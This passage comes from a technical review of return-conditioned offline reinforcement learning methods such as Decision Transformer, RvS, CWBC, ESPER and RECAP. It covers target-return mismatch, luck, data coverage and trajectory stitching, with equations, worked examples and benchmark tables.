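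They then measured the gap between requested and obtained return. For each dataset they requested seven evenly spaced returns, from the bottom 5% of recorded returns to the top 5%, and rescaled this range to 0–100. Decision Transformer missed by an average of 7.2 on HalfCheetah medium-replay and 36.9 on HalfCheetah medium. A policy that always landed in the middle of the range would miss by an average of 28.6.

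Returns vary for different reasons in the two datasets. The medium-replay recordings span many stages of learning, so a higher return reflects better actions. One policy made all the medium recordings, so the better episodes probably owe more to chance than to a different way of running. In that case, the network can learn little from the return, even when the requested value occurs in the data.

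Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, found the same thing over a wider range of targets. They ran 30 episodes at each of many targets, from the lowest to the highest return on the benchmark's scale, and reported the root mean squared error between requested and obtained scores. On HalfCheetah, several models hardly responded to the target, and the return token had almost no influence on Decision Transformer with the medium data. Its error was 29.2. A policy that scored 42.6 every time, which is Decision Transformer's usual score there, would have an error of 29.8 if the targets were spread evenly from 0 to 100.

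This shows that Chen and colleagues' sweeps are not representative of all datasets. It does not contradict the nearly perfect match they saw on HalfCheetah, since they used the medium-replay data.

### Weighting the good trajectories and training on inflated targets

Nguyen and colleagues proposed two changes to training, and called the combination ConserWeightive Behavioral Cloning, or CWBC. One of them, *trajectory weighting*, makes high returns more common in training. If $f(r)$ is how often a return $r$ occurs in the data and $r^\star$ is the highest return, the probability of sampling a trajectory $\tau$ with return $r_\tau$ becomes

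$$\tilde p(\tau) \propto \frac{f(r_\tau)}{f(r_\tau) + \lambda}\, \exp\left(-\frac{|r_\tau - r^\star|}{\kappa}\right)$$

The exponential gives more weight to returns near the best, and the fraction limits how much a very rare return can gain from this. In practice, the program sorts trajectories into 20 bins by return, chooses a bin using these weights and then picks any trajectory in it. Nguyen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01 and $\kappa$ to the distance between the best return and the 90th percentile.

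Suppose half of all trajectories fall in a bin whose average return is $3\kappa$ below the best, and 1% fall in the top bin. The large bin gets a weight of 0.98 × 0.050, or about 0.05, and the top bin gets 0.5, so training draws from the top bin ten times as often as from the large one, instead of a fiftieth as often. If the top bin held only 0.01% of the trajectories, its weight would be about 0.01, so a single exceptional episode cannot dominate training.

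The other change, *conservative regularisation*, tells the network what to do when a target is too high. It takes the trajectories whose return is above the 95th percentile, adds a random positive amount $\varepsilon$ to all their returns-to-go, and trains the network to output the recorded actions anyway. For RvS, which receives the average reward still to earn per step, the extra loss is

$$C(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau, \varepsilon}\left[ \mathbb{1}[r_\tau > \hat r_{95}]\, \frac{1}{|\tau|} \sum_{t=1}^{|\tau|} \left( a_t - \pi_\theta\!\left(s_t, \frac{g_t + \varepsilon}{H - t + 1}\right) \right)^2 \right]$$

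Here $g_t$ is the recorded return-to-go, $H$ is the maximum episode length and $\hat r_{95}$ is the 95th percentile of returns. The amount $\varepsilon$ is always large enough to raise the trajectory's return to at least the best in the data. If the best return is 3,200 and a trajectory earned 3,000, the locomotion settings give an $\varepsilon$ sampled from 200 to about 3,660, so the network trains on targets from 3,200 to about 6,660 paired with good actions.

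For any request above the maximum, the formula gives zero over zero, and the regulariser instead trains the network to imitate the top 5% of trajectories. When Nguyen and colleagues applied the regulariser to all trajectories or to the better half, scores on Walker's medium-replay data were poor, because the network learned to respond to high requests with actions from bad episodes.

On the nine locomotion datasets, with the expert's return as the target, the two changes raised the average score of RvS from 64.6 to 76.5 (18%) and that of Decision Transformer from 66.7 to 71.9 (8%). About 60% of the gain for RvS came from HalfCheetah medium and medium-replay, where its performance had collapsed.

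| RvS trained with | Average score |
|---|---|
| No change | 64.6 |
| Trajectory weighting only | 61.7 |
| Only the top 10% of trajectories | 56.5 |
| Conservative regularisation only | 73.1 |
| Regularisation and the top 10% only | 71.8 |
| Both changes (CWBC) | 76.5 |

Regularisation therefore produced most of the improvement, and weighting helped only in combination with it. Without the regulariser, the performance of a network trained on more of the good trajectories still collapsed when the target return exceeded the maximum in the data.

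A user could also cap the request at the best recorded return. Nguyen and colleagues tried several fixed rules for RvS on the Walker datasets. Requesting 80% of the maximum worked best on the medium data, and requesting the maximum itself worked best on the other two. They also object that a cap rules out any extrapolation. They report that CWBC far exceeded the best recorded return on Qbert and Seaquest, but they used the same Atari targets as Chen and colleagues, so the doubt about scales applies to this result too. CWBC's normalised score on Qbert was 19.1, close to the 17.3 of plain cloning with a transformer.

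### A reasonable request that goes wrong halfway

A target can also move outside the range of the data after the episode has started. Suppose a Hopper agent begins with a target of 3,600, roughly what an expert earns over 1,000 steps. It moves cautiously and has earned 900 after 500 steps. The program subtracts this, leaving a target of 2,700 for the remaining 500 steps.

Expert recordings often contain a return-to-go of 2,700, but usually around step 250. At step 500, even an expert has only about 1,800 left to collect. No recording combines this state and this return-to-go with 500 steps left, so the ideal policy is again undefined, even though the original request was sensible.

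RvS receives the same information as an average per remaining step, which makes the drift easy to see. The agent in this example starts by requesting 3.6 per step. If it keeps earning 1.8 per step, the requested average grows as follows.

| Steps taken | Earned so far | Still requested | Requested per remaining step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3,600 | 3.6 |
| 500 | 900 | 2,700 | 5.4 |
| 900 | 1,620 | 1,980 | 19.8 |
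| 990 | 1,782 | 1,818 | 181.8 |

For RvS, 5.4 is outside the data, and checking that one number would reveal it. For Decision Transformer, each token looks ordinary on its own, and only the combination of return, state and time step is new. Its weak attention to the return token probably protects it here too, because the sensible response to a slow start is to run as well as possible, whatever target return the program supplies.

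Conservative regularisation gives partial protection. It inflates the target at every step of a good trajectory, so the network learns to run well when the target is 5.4 per step at step 500. But it learns this only in the states that the top 5% of trajectories pass through, and an agent that has stumbled or slowed down may not be in one of those states.

The target can also drift too low. If the user asks for a return of 1,000 on Hopper and the agent has already earned 1,500, subtracting the earned reward leaves a target of −500, a return that hardly ever occurs in a task where nearly every upright step earns something. The user can't keep the target fixed and still rely on the theory, because the main guarantee for return-conditioned policies assumes this subtraction. A companion result also requires the remaining target to have some minimum probability in every state.

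### Letting the model predict the return

A more direct solution is to have the model estimate which returns are attainable from its current state, instead of giving it a target return. Trajectory Transformer already did this for its plans, and Chen and colleagues did it in their shortest-path experiment. The approach became important for Decision Transformer when researchers wanted one network to play many games, because a return of 90 is excellent in the Breakout data but poor in Qbert.

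Multi-Game Decision Transformer, a 2022 model from Google researchers, plays dozens of Atari games with a single network. It places the return after the observation in the sequence and learns to predict it like any other token. At test time, the program shifts the predicted distribution towards high returns:

$$P(R \mid \text{history, expert}) \propto P_\theta(R \mid \text{history})\, e^{\kappa R}$$

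It samples a return from the shifted distribution and conditions the action on that return. Kumar and colleagues derived the same weighting in 2019.

Suppose the model predicts a return of 20 with probability 0.6, 40 with 0.39 and 60 with 0.01, and that $\kappa$ is 0.1. After the shift, the probabilities are 0.15, 0.72 and 0.14. The program will usually set a target of 40, which the data support well, and sometimes 60, whereas a user guessing the target might have chosen 100.

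A trained network gives even impossible returns a small probability, however, and the exponential magnifies such mistakes. If the model also gave a return of 120 a probability of 0.0001, the shift would raise it to about 0.35. Choosing $\kappa$ therefore carries a milder form of the risk of choosing a target by hand.

*Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) compares the returns that the transformer predicts with those in the offline dataset, and corrects the predictions according to how accurate they have been. This gives a target for each game without human knowledge of its scoring.

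Reinformer, from 2024, predicts a high return directly instead of shifting a distribution. It trains its return prediction with an asymmetric squared error, the loss that IQL uses for its value estimates. With $u$ the recorded return-to-go minus the predicted one, the loss is

$$L(u) = \left| m - \mathbb{1}(u < 0) \right| u^2$$

With $m = 0.5$ this is an ordinary squared error and the model predicts the average. With $m$ close to 1, the loss penalises underestimates far more than overestimates, so the prediction moves towards the highest return in the data. If returns of 0 and 10 are equally common after a certain history, the model predicts 5 for $m = 0.5$, 9 for $m = 0.9$ and 9.9 for $m = 0.99$. It does not go above 10, because a higher prediction would overestimate every recorded return.

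Predicting the return also removes the drift, because the model makes a new estimate at each step from the current history. The Hopper agent that has earned 900 in 500 steps would condition on what agents in comparable recordings went on to earn, perhaps 1,800, instead of the 2,700 remaining from its initial target. However, the user can no longer choose a level of performance, and the highest recorded return may reflect luck rather than skill.

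### Making the obtained return match the request

For users who do want to choose the level, research since 2024 has tried to make models respond to the target. Tanaka and colleagues designed RADT, which keeps returns-to-go out of the main sequence. States and actions first attend to one another, then attend only to returns in a separate step, so all the attention weight in that step goes to return tokens. The return-to-go at each time step also scales and shifts the vectors of that step's state and action, much as the predicted future does in DT-JEPA.

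The average gap between requested and obtained return fell from 19.5 to 10.8 (45%) across the paper's twelve locomotion datasets, and from 67.2 to 21.0 (69%) across four Atari games, with most of the Atari improvement on Qbert. The paper's introduction gives 54.9% and 34.4%, which look more like the share of the gap that remained.

RADT also improved ordinary scores in some cases, such as Hopper medium, where it scored 93.7 and Decision Transformer scored 67.6. But the targets in its matching tests all lay between the bottom and top 5% of recorded returns, so those tests did not cover targets outside the data. A model that cannot bypass the return may need extra protection there, because DT-Concat also responded strongly to the target and then failed outside the data.

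*Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) goes further and conditions on only the current return-to-go, through a similar scaling and shifting. It argues that the history of returns is unnecessary and lowers performance. The history adds little because the previous return-to-go equals the current one plus the reward earned in between, and that reward usually depends on a state and an action that the model already has.

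Yang and Zhang changed the training objective instead. Their method, Q-ALIGN DT, learns a Q-function alongside the transformer and requires that a higher target should never lead to a worse action. During training, the program adds a random amount $\delta$ to all returns-to-go in the context and compares the action $\hat a^\delta$ that results with the original action $\hat a$. If the change in value has the wrong sign, the model pays a penalty:

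$$L_{\text{align}} = \sum_i \left| Q(s_i, \hat a_i^{\delta}) - Q(s_i, \hat a_i) \right| \quad \text{over steps where } \operatorname{sgn}(\delta)\left( Q(s_i, \hat a_i^{\delta}) - Q(s_i, \hat a_i) \right) < 0$$

For example, if raising the target by 500 lowers the value of the chosen action from 100 to 90, the penalty is 10. If the value rises to 105 or 150, there is no penalty. The loss enforces only the order of the two values, and Yang and Zhang argue that this makes it less vulnerable to errors in the size of the Q-function's estimates.

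The table below shows their results on the nine locomotion datasets, except for Decision Transformer's average score, which comes from Chen and colleagues. Decision ConvFormer replaces attention with convolutions. QT and QCS train the transformer both to imitate the data and to choose actions with a high Q-value.

| Model | Average score | Error between requested and obtained score |
|---|---|---|
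| Decision Transformer | 74.7 | 21.4 |
| Decision ConvFormer | 82.2 | 17.9 |
| QT | 89.8 | 34.2 |
| QCS | 90.3 | 32.8 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | 95.2 | 9.0 |

QT and QCS score well but follow the target return less closely than Decision Transformer. On Walker medium-expert, QT's error was 63.7, close to that of a policy that scored about 112 at every target. Training for a high Q-value pushes such models towards the actions with the highest estimated value, whatever return the user requests. A benchmark that reports only the best score does not measure how closely a model follows the target.

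Control over return can help a model perform a new task. Yang and Zhang trained their model, Q-ALIGN DT, on HalfCheetah medium-expert and then tested it on an unseen task in which the robot must run at a given speed. They changed only the target return, which they calculated as a linear function of the speed. Q-ALIGN DT averaged −142, where 0 would be perfect tracking, and the other models trained on the same data averaged between −755 and −1,299. A method trained on the speed task itself, with expert examples as prompts, reached −39.

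Yang and Zhang prove that as the target grows without limit, their policy approaches the action with the highest Q-value. The proof assumes that the dataset covers every action, which offline datasets rarely do. Where coverage is poor, the policy's response to a target beyond the data depends on the Q-function's estimates for untried actions, which return conditioning was meant to avoid. The imitation loss limits the harm from errors in those estimates but does not remove the dependence on them.

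*Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a Q-function only to check actions at test time. The system, Doctor, draws several targets from a small interval around the user's target $g$, generates one action for each, and executes the action whose estimated value is closest to $g$. If the target is 60 and the candidates have estimated values of 48, 55 and 71, it picks the one with 55.

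The paper defines a target as feasible in a given situation if some action that the Q-function can evaluate reliably has that value, or one arbitrarily close to it. If the user asks for 200 with the same three candidates, the target is infeasible and Doctor picks the one worth 71. Doctor therefore responds to an excessive request with the best of the proposed actions, provided the transformer still proposes sensible ones when its prompts are all close to 200.

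Pei and colleagues tested this by removing many of the high-return trajectories from the locomotion data. Doctor's returns stayed closer to the requested ones than those of other return-conditioned models. In EpiCare, a simulation of long-term medical treatment, changing the target return made the same policy more cautious or more aggressive, trading clinical benefit against the risk of adverse events.

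## When the requested return is in the data: luck, coverage and stitching

A return-conditioned policy can act badly even when the requested return occurs in the data. Some high returns come from luck, which the policy cannot repeat. Others are so rare that a dataset of realistic size contains few examples of them. Sometimes the best behaviour combines parts of several trajectories and would earn a return that no recorded episode reached.

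### A guarantee with three conditions

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved how far a return-conditioned policy can fall short of its target if it has unlimited data and a perfect network. Their theorem has three conditions. From every starting state, the behaviour policy must earn the requested return with probability at least $\alpha$, which is the return coverage. The environment must be nearly deterministic: each action in each state has a usual reward and a usual next state, and anything else happens with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Finally, the remaining target must fall by exactly the reward received, as it does in Decision Transformer. If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and an episode lasts $H$ steps, then

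$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)] - J(\pi_f) \le \varepsilon \left( \frac{1}{\alpha} + 2 \right) H^2$$

Here $f(s_1)$ is the target return in the starting state $s_1$, and $J(\pi_f)$ is the average return the policy earns when it follows this target. The left-hand side is therefore how far the policy falls short of its target on average.

The ratio $\varepsilon/\alpha$ measures how much of the imitated behaviour may have been due to luck. If 1 in 100 recorded episodes earned the requested return, and a lucky event with probability 1 in 1,000 could also produce it, then up to a tenth of the episodes the policy imitates may have succeeded by luck. One factor of $H$ comes from the number of steps at which something unusual can happen, and the other from the return the agent can lose when it does.

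Episodes in the locomotion tasks usually last 1,000 steps, so $H^2$ is a million. If the behaviour policy earns the requested return in 10% of episodes, the bound is 12 million times $\varepsilon$. The return cannot exceed 1,000, so the bound guarantees nothing unless $\varepsilon$ is below 1 in 12,000. To guarantee a shortfall of at most 100, $\varepsilon$ must be no more than 1 in 120,000, so at most about one episode in 120 can contain any unusual event. Real policies may do much better than this worst case, but for long tasks the bound gives a useful guarantee only in environments with almost no randomness.

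If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the right-hand side is zero for any horizon and any positive coverage, and the policy earns exactly the return the user requests. A user who requests the best achievable return then gets an optimal policy. The starting state may still vary at random, so this case can include many robot tasks.

### High returns that come from luck

A choice between two actions shows how the guarantee fails. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.9. The gamble gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.1. The behaviour policy chooses each action with probability 0.5.

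A user who wants the best recorded return asks for 1. Every recording with that return contains the gamble, because the safe action never pays more than 0.9. The ideal return-conditioned policy always gambles, and earns 0.1 on average instead of the 0.9 it could have earned. More data would not help, because the policy has correctly learned which action precedes a return of 1.

In this case, the user could fix the problem by asking for 0.9. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also constructed a case that no target return fixes. Both actions give a return of either 1 or 0. The good action returns 1 90% of the time and the poor one 10%, but the behaviour policy chooses the good action only 10% of the time. In 1,000 recordings, the counts would be about as follows.

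| Action | Times chosen | Paid 1 | Paid 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Poor | 900 | 90 | 810 |

The two actions produced equally many successes, so a policy conditioned on a return of 1 picks each half the time and earns 0.5 on average. If conditioned on 0, the only other return in the data, it picks the good action about 1% of the time. Conditioning on 1 improves on the behaviour policy, which earns 0.18, but a learner that averaged the outcomes of each action would estimate their values as 0.9 and 0.1, choose the better one, and earn 0.9 on average.

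Trajectory Transformer's beam search can make a similar mistake when it selects futures with lucky transitions. Filtering trajectories by return does not help either. In *Dichotomy of Control*, Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained policies on 1,000 samples from this two-action problem. Cloning only the successful attempts produced a policy as evenly split between the actions as the return-conditioned one.

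### Conditioning on what happens on average

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, asked which outcomes a policy can reliably reproduce if it imitates the episodes that reached them. Their answer is that knowing the outcome must not change the probabilities of the environment's responses. If $I(\tau)$ is the outcome of trajectory $\tau$ and $z$ the outcome requested, the condition is

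$$p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}) = p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, I(\tau) = z)$$

Returns violate this condition in any game of chance. A bet that wins half the time overall wins every time in the episodes where the bettor got the prize.

"You Can't Count on Luck" gives a gambling example with three actions, which the behaviour policy chooses equally often. The first always pays 1. The second pays 1 half of the time and loses 6 otherwise, so it averages −2.5. The third never pays exactly 1 and averages −5. Among the recorded episodes with a return of 1, two thirds therefore contain the first action and one third the second. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 imitates this mixture and earns 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2.5, or about −0.17, on average.

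Their remedy, ESPER, replaces each trajectory's return with the average return of similar trajectories. A recurrent network first sorts the trajectories into clusters $I$, and two other networks use the cluster as an input. One predicts the agent's actions and the other predicts the environment's next state. The clustering network minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[ -\beta_{\text{act}} \log p(a_t \mid s_t, I) + \beta_{\text{adv}} \log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t, a_t, I) \right]$$

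where the two constants $\beta_{\text{act}}$ and $\beta_{\text{adv}}$ set the balance between the terms. The clusters should thus help to predict what the agent does, but should not help to predict how the environment responds. In the gambling example, a cluster of winning bets would make the next state easier to predict, so the loss pushes the network towards clusters that contain one action each, with wins and losses together. Their average returns are 1, −2.5 and −5. ESPER then labels every trajectory with its cluster's average and trains an ordinary return-conditioned policy on these labels. A request for 1 now selects the sure payment.

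Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on this problem and on two games involving chance, scored so that 1 is the highest average return a policy could earn. In Connect Four, the opponent neglects the rightmost column 20% of the time. Half of the recorded games come from near-optimal play, and the other half from an agent that stacks its pieces in that column, which works only if the opponent does not block it. Both can end in a win, so a model asked for a win imitates a mix of sound play and a trick that usually fails. In 2048, a sliding puzzle where new tiles appear at random, the player wins by making a 128 tile.

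| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper's table lists 0.8 for Decision Transformer on Connect Four, but its text gives a maximum of 0.2, which corresponds to winning 60% of games. A feedforward network with the same return labels scored 0.24, so 0.2 is probably the right figure. On 2048, Decision Transformer did no better with five million recorded steps than with 5% of them, as the theory predicts when more data cannot remove the error. CQL solves the gambling problem because Q-learning averages over outcomes.

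In a deterministic environment, the next state is predictable, so only the action term matters. Each trajectory can then have its own cluster, and ESPER becomes ordinary return conditioning. On the nine D4RL locomotion datasets, ESPER averaged 64.2, against 62.7 for the Decision Transformer that Paster and colleagues trained. ESPER depends on a good model of the environment and on adversarial training, which trains networks against each other and can give different results after small changes in settings.

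Dichotomy of Control pursues the same goal without using returns as labels at all. Yang and colleagues object that ESPER gives two quite different behaviours the same label if their average returns are equal, so that one policy has to cover both. They also point out that it ignores randomness in the rewards. Their model compresses the next 20 steps of a recording into a vector $z$ and conditions the policy on that. Two constraints keep luck out of $z$:

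$$\text{MI}(z; r_t \mid h_t) = \text{MI}(z; s_{t+1} \mid h_t) = 0$$

MI is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable helps to predict another. The history $h_t$ is everything in the episode up to and including the action at step $t$. Given that history, $z$ must not help to predict the reward or the next state, but it can still contain information about which actions the agent will take.

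A separate network learns $V(z)$, the average return of recordings with a given $z$. At test time, the program samples many values of $z$ and follows the policy for the one with the highest $V(z)$. Yang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and exact constraints, $V(z)$ equals the policy's average return. They also found an error in an early version of ESPER's theory, which had required independence given only the latest state and action. Paster and colleagues corrected the theory to require independence given the whole history, although they found that conditioning on the latest state works well in practice.

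On the two-action problem with equally many successes, Dichotomy of Control chose nearly optimally at every success rate tested. Yang and colleagues also used FrozenLake, a grid of ice on which the agent may slip sideways, and varied the share of random actions in the data. With 30% random actions, Dichotomy of Control and Decision Transformer performed similarly. With 70%, Decision Transformer was hardly better than behavioural cloning, while Dichotomy of Control still learned reasonable policies. It also generally beat Decision Transformer on simulated robots with noise added to their actions, most clearly on HalfCheetah and Humanoid.

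### Rare returns in a world without chance

Good returns can be rare in the data even when the environment is deterministic. Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed such a problem, with only four states and two actions per state, that a return-conditioned policy cannot learn from any realistic amount of data.

The agent first chooses between two branches. On the good branch, the right action gives a reward of 1 at each step, but the behaviour policy chooses it only 10% of the time. On the poor branch, the right action gives 0.5, and the behaviour policy chooses it half of the time. A return of 5 requires five right actions on the good branch and ten on the poor one. The probabilities are proportional to $0.1^5$ and $0.5^{10}$, so the poor branch produces this return about 98 times as often. If a user asks for a return of 5, the agent therefore takes the poor branch almost every time, and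 asking for slightly more makes the good branch even less likely.

Only a return above $H/2$ indicates the good branch, because the poor branch cannot yield that much. The behaviour policy earns such a return with probability at most $10^{-H/2}$, which is one in ten billion for a 20-step episode. Q-learning only needs data that covers each of the eight state-action pairs, since it can compute the value of the good branch from single steps.

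There is no conflict with the theorem, which assumes unlimited data. For a finite dataset, Brandfonbrener and colleagues derived another bound:

$$J(\pi_f) - J(\hat\pi_f) \le \frac{C}{\alpha} H^2 \sqrt{2L}$$

Here $\hat\pi_f$ is the trained policy, $L$ its remaining training error, and $C$ the largest factor by which the ideal policy visits any state more often than the behaviour policy. The coverage $\alpha$ must now hold for the remaining target in every state, and a tiny $\alpha$ magnifies even a small training error. In this analysis, the error from limited data shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

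A simulated experiment showed the same problem with neural networks. Brandfonbrener and colleagues recorded 100 episodes of a point moving across a plane in a random walk that drifted towards the top right, with a goal region in the centre. They labelled the recordings with three reward functions. When reward increased gradually towards the goal, Decision Transformer and RvS, its feedforward counterpart, did well, although not as well as IQL. When only the goal region gave a reward, they had trouble. In the hardest version, each step in a ring around the goal gave a reward of −1, and a random walk that reached the goal usually spent more time in the ring than in the goal region. Almost no recorded episode had a positive return, and neither return-conditioned method learned to get one.

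Results on D4RL were more mixed. IQL and TD3+BC, which both learn Q-functions, did better than the return-conditioned methods on most datasets, especially in AntMaze. But when trained on 25 human demonstrations of a simulated hand turning a pen, Decision Transformer beat both. TD3+BC was unstable there because the data covered so few states. With 5,000 expert trajectories on the same task, the methods with Q-functions recovered.

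Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Free from Bellman Completeness*, offer one explanation for such wins. Q-learning fits a series of training targets, so its network must be able to represent every one of these targets, not just the final Q-function. This property is called *Bellman completeness*. They constructed a family of problems in which the final Q-function has a simple shape but the rewards jump up and down from state to state. If the network starts at zero, its first targets are those rewards. A two-layer Q-network then needs a number of units that grows in proportion to the number of states, whereas a return-conditioned policy needs a fixed number. The advantage exists only if the data contain an expert trajectory for the policy to imitate.

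### Two trajectories that cross

Suppose one recording starts at A, passes through M and ends in a dead end, with a return of 0. Another starts at B, passes through M and reaches the goal, with a return of 1. An agent at A could reach the goal by going to M and then following the second recording. Q-learning finds this route because it passes the value of M back to A.

A return-conditioned model never receives that information. Every recording from A has a return of 0, so a request for 1 at A is outside the data, although 1 is a common return elsewhere. If the agent reaches M anyway, a network without memory may head for the goal, because the pair (M, 1) is in the data. Decision Transformer also receives the history, which helped it on Atari but makes stitching harder here, because no recording contains A, then M, then a return-to-go of 1.

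Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this by limiting the moving point's paths with a wall. In an easy dataset, some recordings went upwards from the start and others went from the left side to the goal. RvS did almost as well as the Q-learning methods, but Decision Transformer failed completely because it kept repeating the full upward trajectories. When the researchers added recordings that went from the start to the right, RvS failed too. Its earlier success had come from copying the most common behaviour until it reached states where the return was informative, so the requested return had not caused the stitching.

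Zhou and colleagues prove that a network without memory can fail even if the data contain every action in every state. A small example shows why. From the start, actions $a$ and $b$ both lead to M, where the agent chooses $c$ or $d$. Take two environments, each with two recordings:

| | Recordings | Rewards | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | $a$ then $c$; $b$ then $d$ | $a$ = 1, $b$ = 0, $c$ = 0, $d$ = 1 | $a$ then $d$, return 2 |
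| Environment 2 | $a$ then $d$; $b$ then $c$ | $a$ = 0, $b$ = 1, $c$ = 0, $d$ = 1 | $b$ then $d$, return 2 |

Every recording has a return of 1. The training examples are the same in both environments: $a$ and $b$ at the start with a return-to-go of 1, $c$ at M with 0, and $d$ at M with 1. The network must therefore learn the same policy for both, and whatever that policy does at the start, it loses at least half a point on average in one of them. A learner that kept the individual rewards would not have this problem.

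Decision Transformer can recover each reward from two successive returns-to-go, but Zhou and colleagues also prove a weaker result for it. When the requested return is 2, it has no example to follow. If it then mixes the recorded behaviours, as they assume, it will sometimes choose the wrong first action, whatever its context length.

### The shortest paths and the mazes

The original Decision Transformer paper contains an example of stitching. In the shortest-path experiment, Chen and colleagues trained on 1,000 random walks through a graph and found that 15.8% of the generated paths joined segments of different walks. The other paths already existed as segments of single walks.

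Unlike the standard Decision Transformer, the model in the graph experiment predicted its own return-to-go at each node and favoured high values, so its target could rise when it reached a node from which some walks had been short. The graph was also small and the walks random, so the data contained many ways to leave each node. Chen and colleagues did not set the target this way in their other experiments.

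AntMaze is a harder test because many recordings never reach the test goal. The table gives the success rates that Janner and colleagues report, as percentages of attempts. "Play" and "diverse" refer to two ways of choosing the start and goal points in the recordings.

| Maze | Behavioural cloning | Decision Transformer | IQL | Trajectory Transformer with IQL's Q-function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 54.6 | 59.2 | 87.5 | 100.0 |
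| Medium, play | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.2 | 93.3 |
| Medium, diverse | 0.0 | 0.0 | 70.0 | 100.0 |
| Large, play | 0.0 | 0.0 | 39.6 | 66.7 |
| Large, diverse | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.5 | 60.0 |
| Average | 10.9 | 11.8 | 63.2 | 84.0 |

In the AntMaze tasks, Decision Transformer did barely better than behaviour cloning, and neither ever reached the goal in the larger mazes. The physics is deterministic, so luck cannot explain these failures. The remaining explanations are that high returns are rare in the data and that the methods cannot stitch together parts of different trajectories. Trajectory Transformer did well in all the mazes, but it used IQL's Q-function.

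### Repairs: better labels, shorter memory, simulated episodes

Q-learning Decision Transformer (2023) corrects the return-to-go labels with a value function learned by CQL. It goes through each trajectory backwards and replaces the recorded return-to-go with the learned value wherever that value is higher. In the crossing example, the recording from A gets a return-to-go of 1 for going to M, because the value function has learned from the other recording that M can lead to the goal. The model then has an example to follow when a return of 1 is requested at A. However, Q-learning's errors on untried actions can carry over into the new labels.

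The history remains a problem, because the recording from A still continues into the dead end. Elastic Decision Transformer, from the same year, changes the context length during the episode. It estimates the highest return that could follow for each of several lengths, using the same kind of asymmetric loss as Reinformer, and acts on the length with the highest estimate. At M, a short history leaves out A, so the situation looks like the successful recording. A long history is better when the agent is already on a good path.

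Zhou and colleagues' method, MBRCSL, creates the missing trajectories instead. It trains a model of the environment and a model of the behaviour policy, then uses them to simulate complete episodes. The behaviour model chooses actions from the current state alone, so an episode that starts at A can leave M by either exit. MBRCSL keeps only the simulated episodes whose predicted return exceeds the highest return in the data, and trains a return-conditioned policy on those.

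One test of MBRCSL used a maze where half the recorded trajectories follow a long detour to the goal and the other half follow a short cut that stops partway. The best recorded return was 71.8. MBRCSL averaged 91.5, Decision Transformer 57.2 and cloning the top 10% of the data 54.0. MOPO, which combines a learned simulator with value functions, averaged 77.9, but its results varied widely between training runs.

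Three robot arm tasks each had two phases, such as opening a drawer and then taking an object out of it, and no recording contained both.

| Success rate | MBRCSL | CQL | Behavioural cloning | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place an object | 48% | 22% | 7% | 0% |
| Take an object from a closed drawer | 51% | 11% | 38% | 0% |
| Take an object from a blocked drawer | 68% | 34% | 61% | 0% |

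The cloning policy generated the simulated episodes, so the difference between its results and MBRCSL's is the gain from selecting the successful episodes and training on them. That gain is large in the pick-and-place task but only 7 points in the blocked-drawer task.

Simulation makes episodes easy to generate but does not make good choices more likely. In the problem where a useful return has a probability of one in ten billion, the program would still need about ten billion simulated episodes to find one. Keeping only the episodes with the highest predicted returns also favours those in which the model's predictions were too high or the simulated agent was lucky. Zhou and colleagues list environments with randomness as an open problem for the method.

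### Conditioning on advantage

ESPER's cluster averages and the relabelled returns both replace what happened in one episode with an estimate of what usually happens. Another option is to condition the policy only on whether an action's advantage was positive, meaning the action was better than usual for its state. Kumar and colleagues had already conditioned on the advantage itself in 2019.

The robotics company Physical Intelligence has since scaled up this idea for its vision-language-action models. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, describe a training method called RECAP. It first trains a value function $V$, which takes camera images and an instruction and predicts how close the robot is to finishing the task. The training labels are simply the recorded returns, sorted into 201 bins, so there is no maximum over untried actions as in Q-learning. The advantage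 of a recorded action is then

$$A(o_t, a_t) = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

for the observation $o_t$ and a look-ahead of $N$ steps. RECAP turns this number into a yes-or-no label $I$, which marks whether the action was an improvement, and trains the policy by supervised learning on all the data with the label as an extra input. At test time, the robot always receives the label for an improvement.

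In the choice between a sure 0.9 and a 10% chance of 1, the value of the starting state is 0.5. The safe action always gets a positive label, and the gamble gets one only in the 10% of cases where it wins. A policy conditioned on a positive label therefore chooses the safe action 91% of the time, whereas one conditioned on a return of 1 never chooses it. Luck still affects the labels, however, because each label depends on a single recorded outcome instead of the average. In the table with 90 successes for each action, every success gets a positive label, so the policy still picks each action half of the time. With a Q-function that averaged the outcomes, every use of the good action would be labelled an improvement, and no use of the poor one would be. RECAP's value function averages over luck that comes after the look-ahead, but not over luck within it.

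The look-ahead also determines whether the policy can stitch. In the crossing example, the value of A is 0 and the value of M is 0.5, since one of the two episodes through M reached the goal. With a look-ahead of one step, going from A to M has an advantage of 0.5 and counts as an improvement, although no episode from A reached the goal. With a look-ahead to the end of the episode, the advantage is 0.

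Asking for an improvement also avoids having to choose a target return. Wherever recorded actions differ in quality, some are better than average, so the label is rarely missing from the data. There is no remaining target to drift out of range. However, the user can no longer ask for a particular level of performance.

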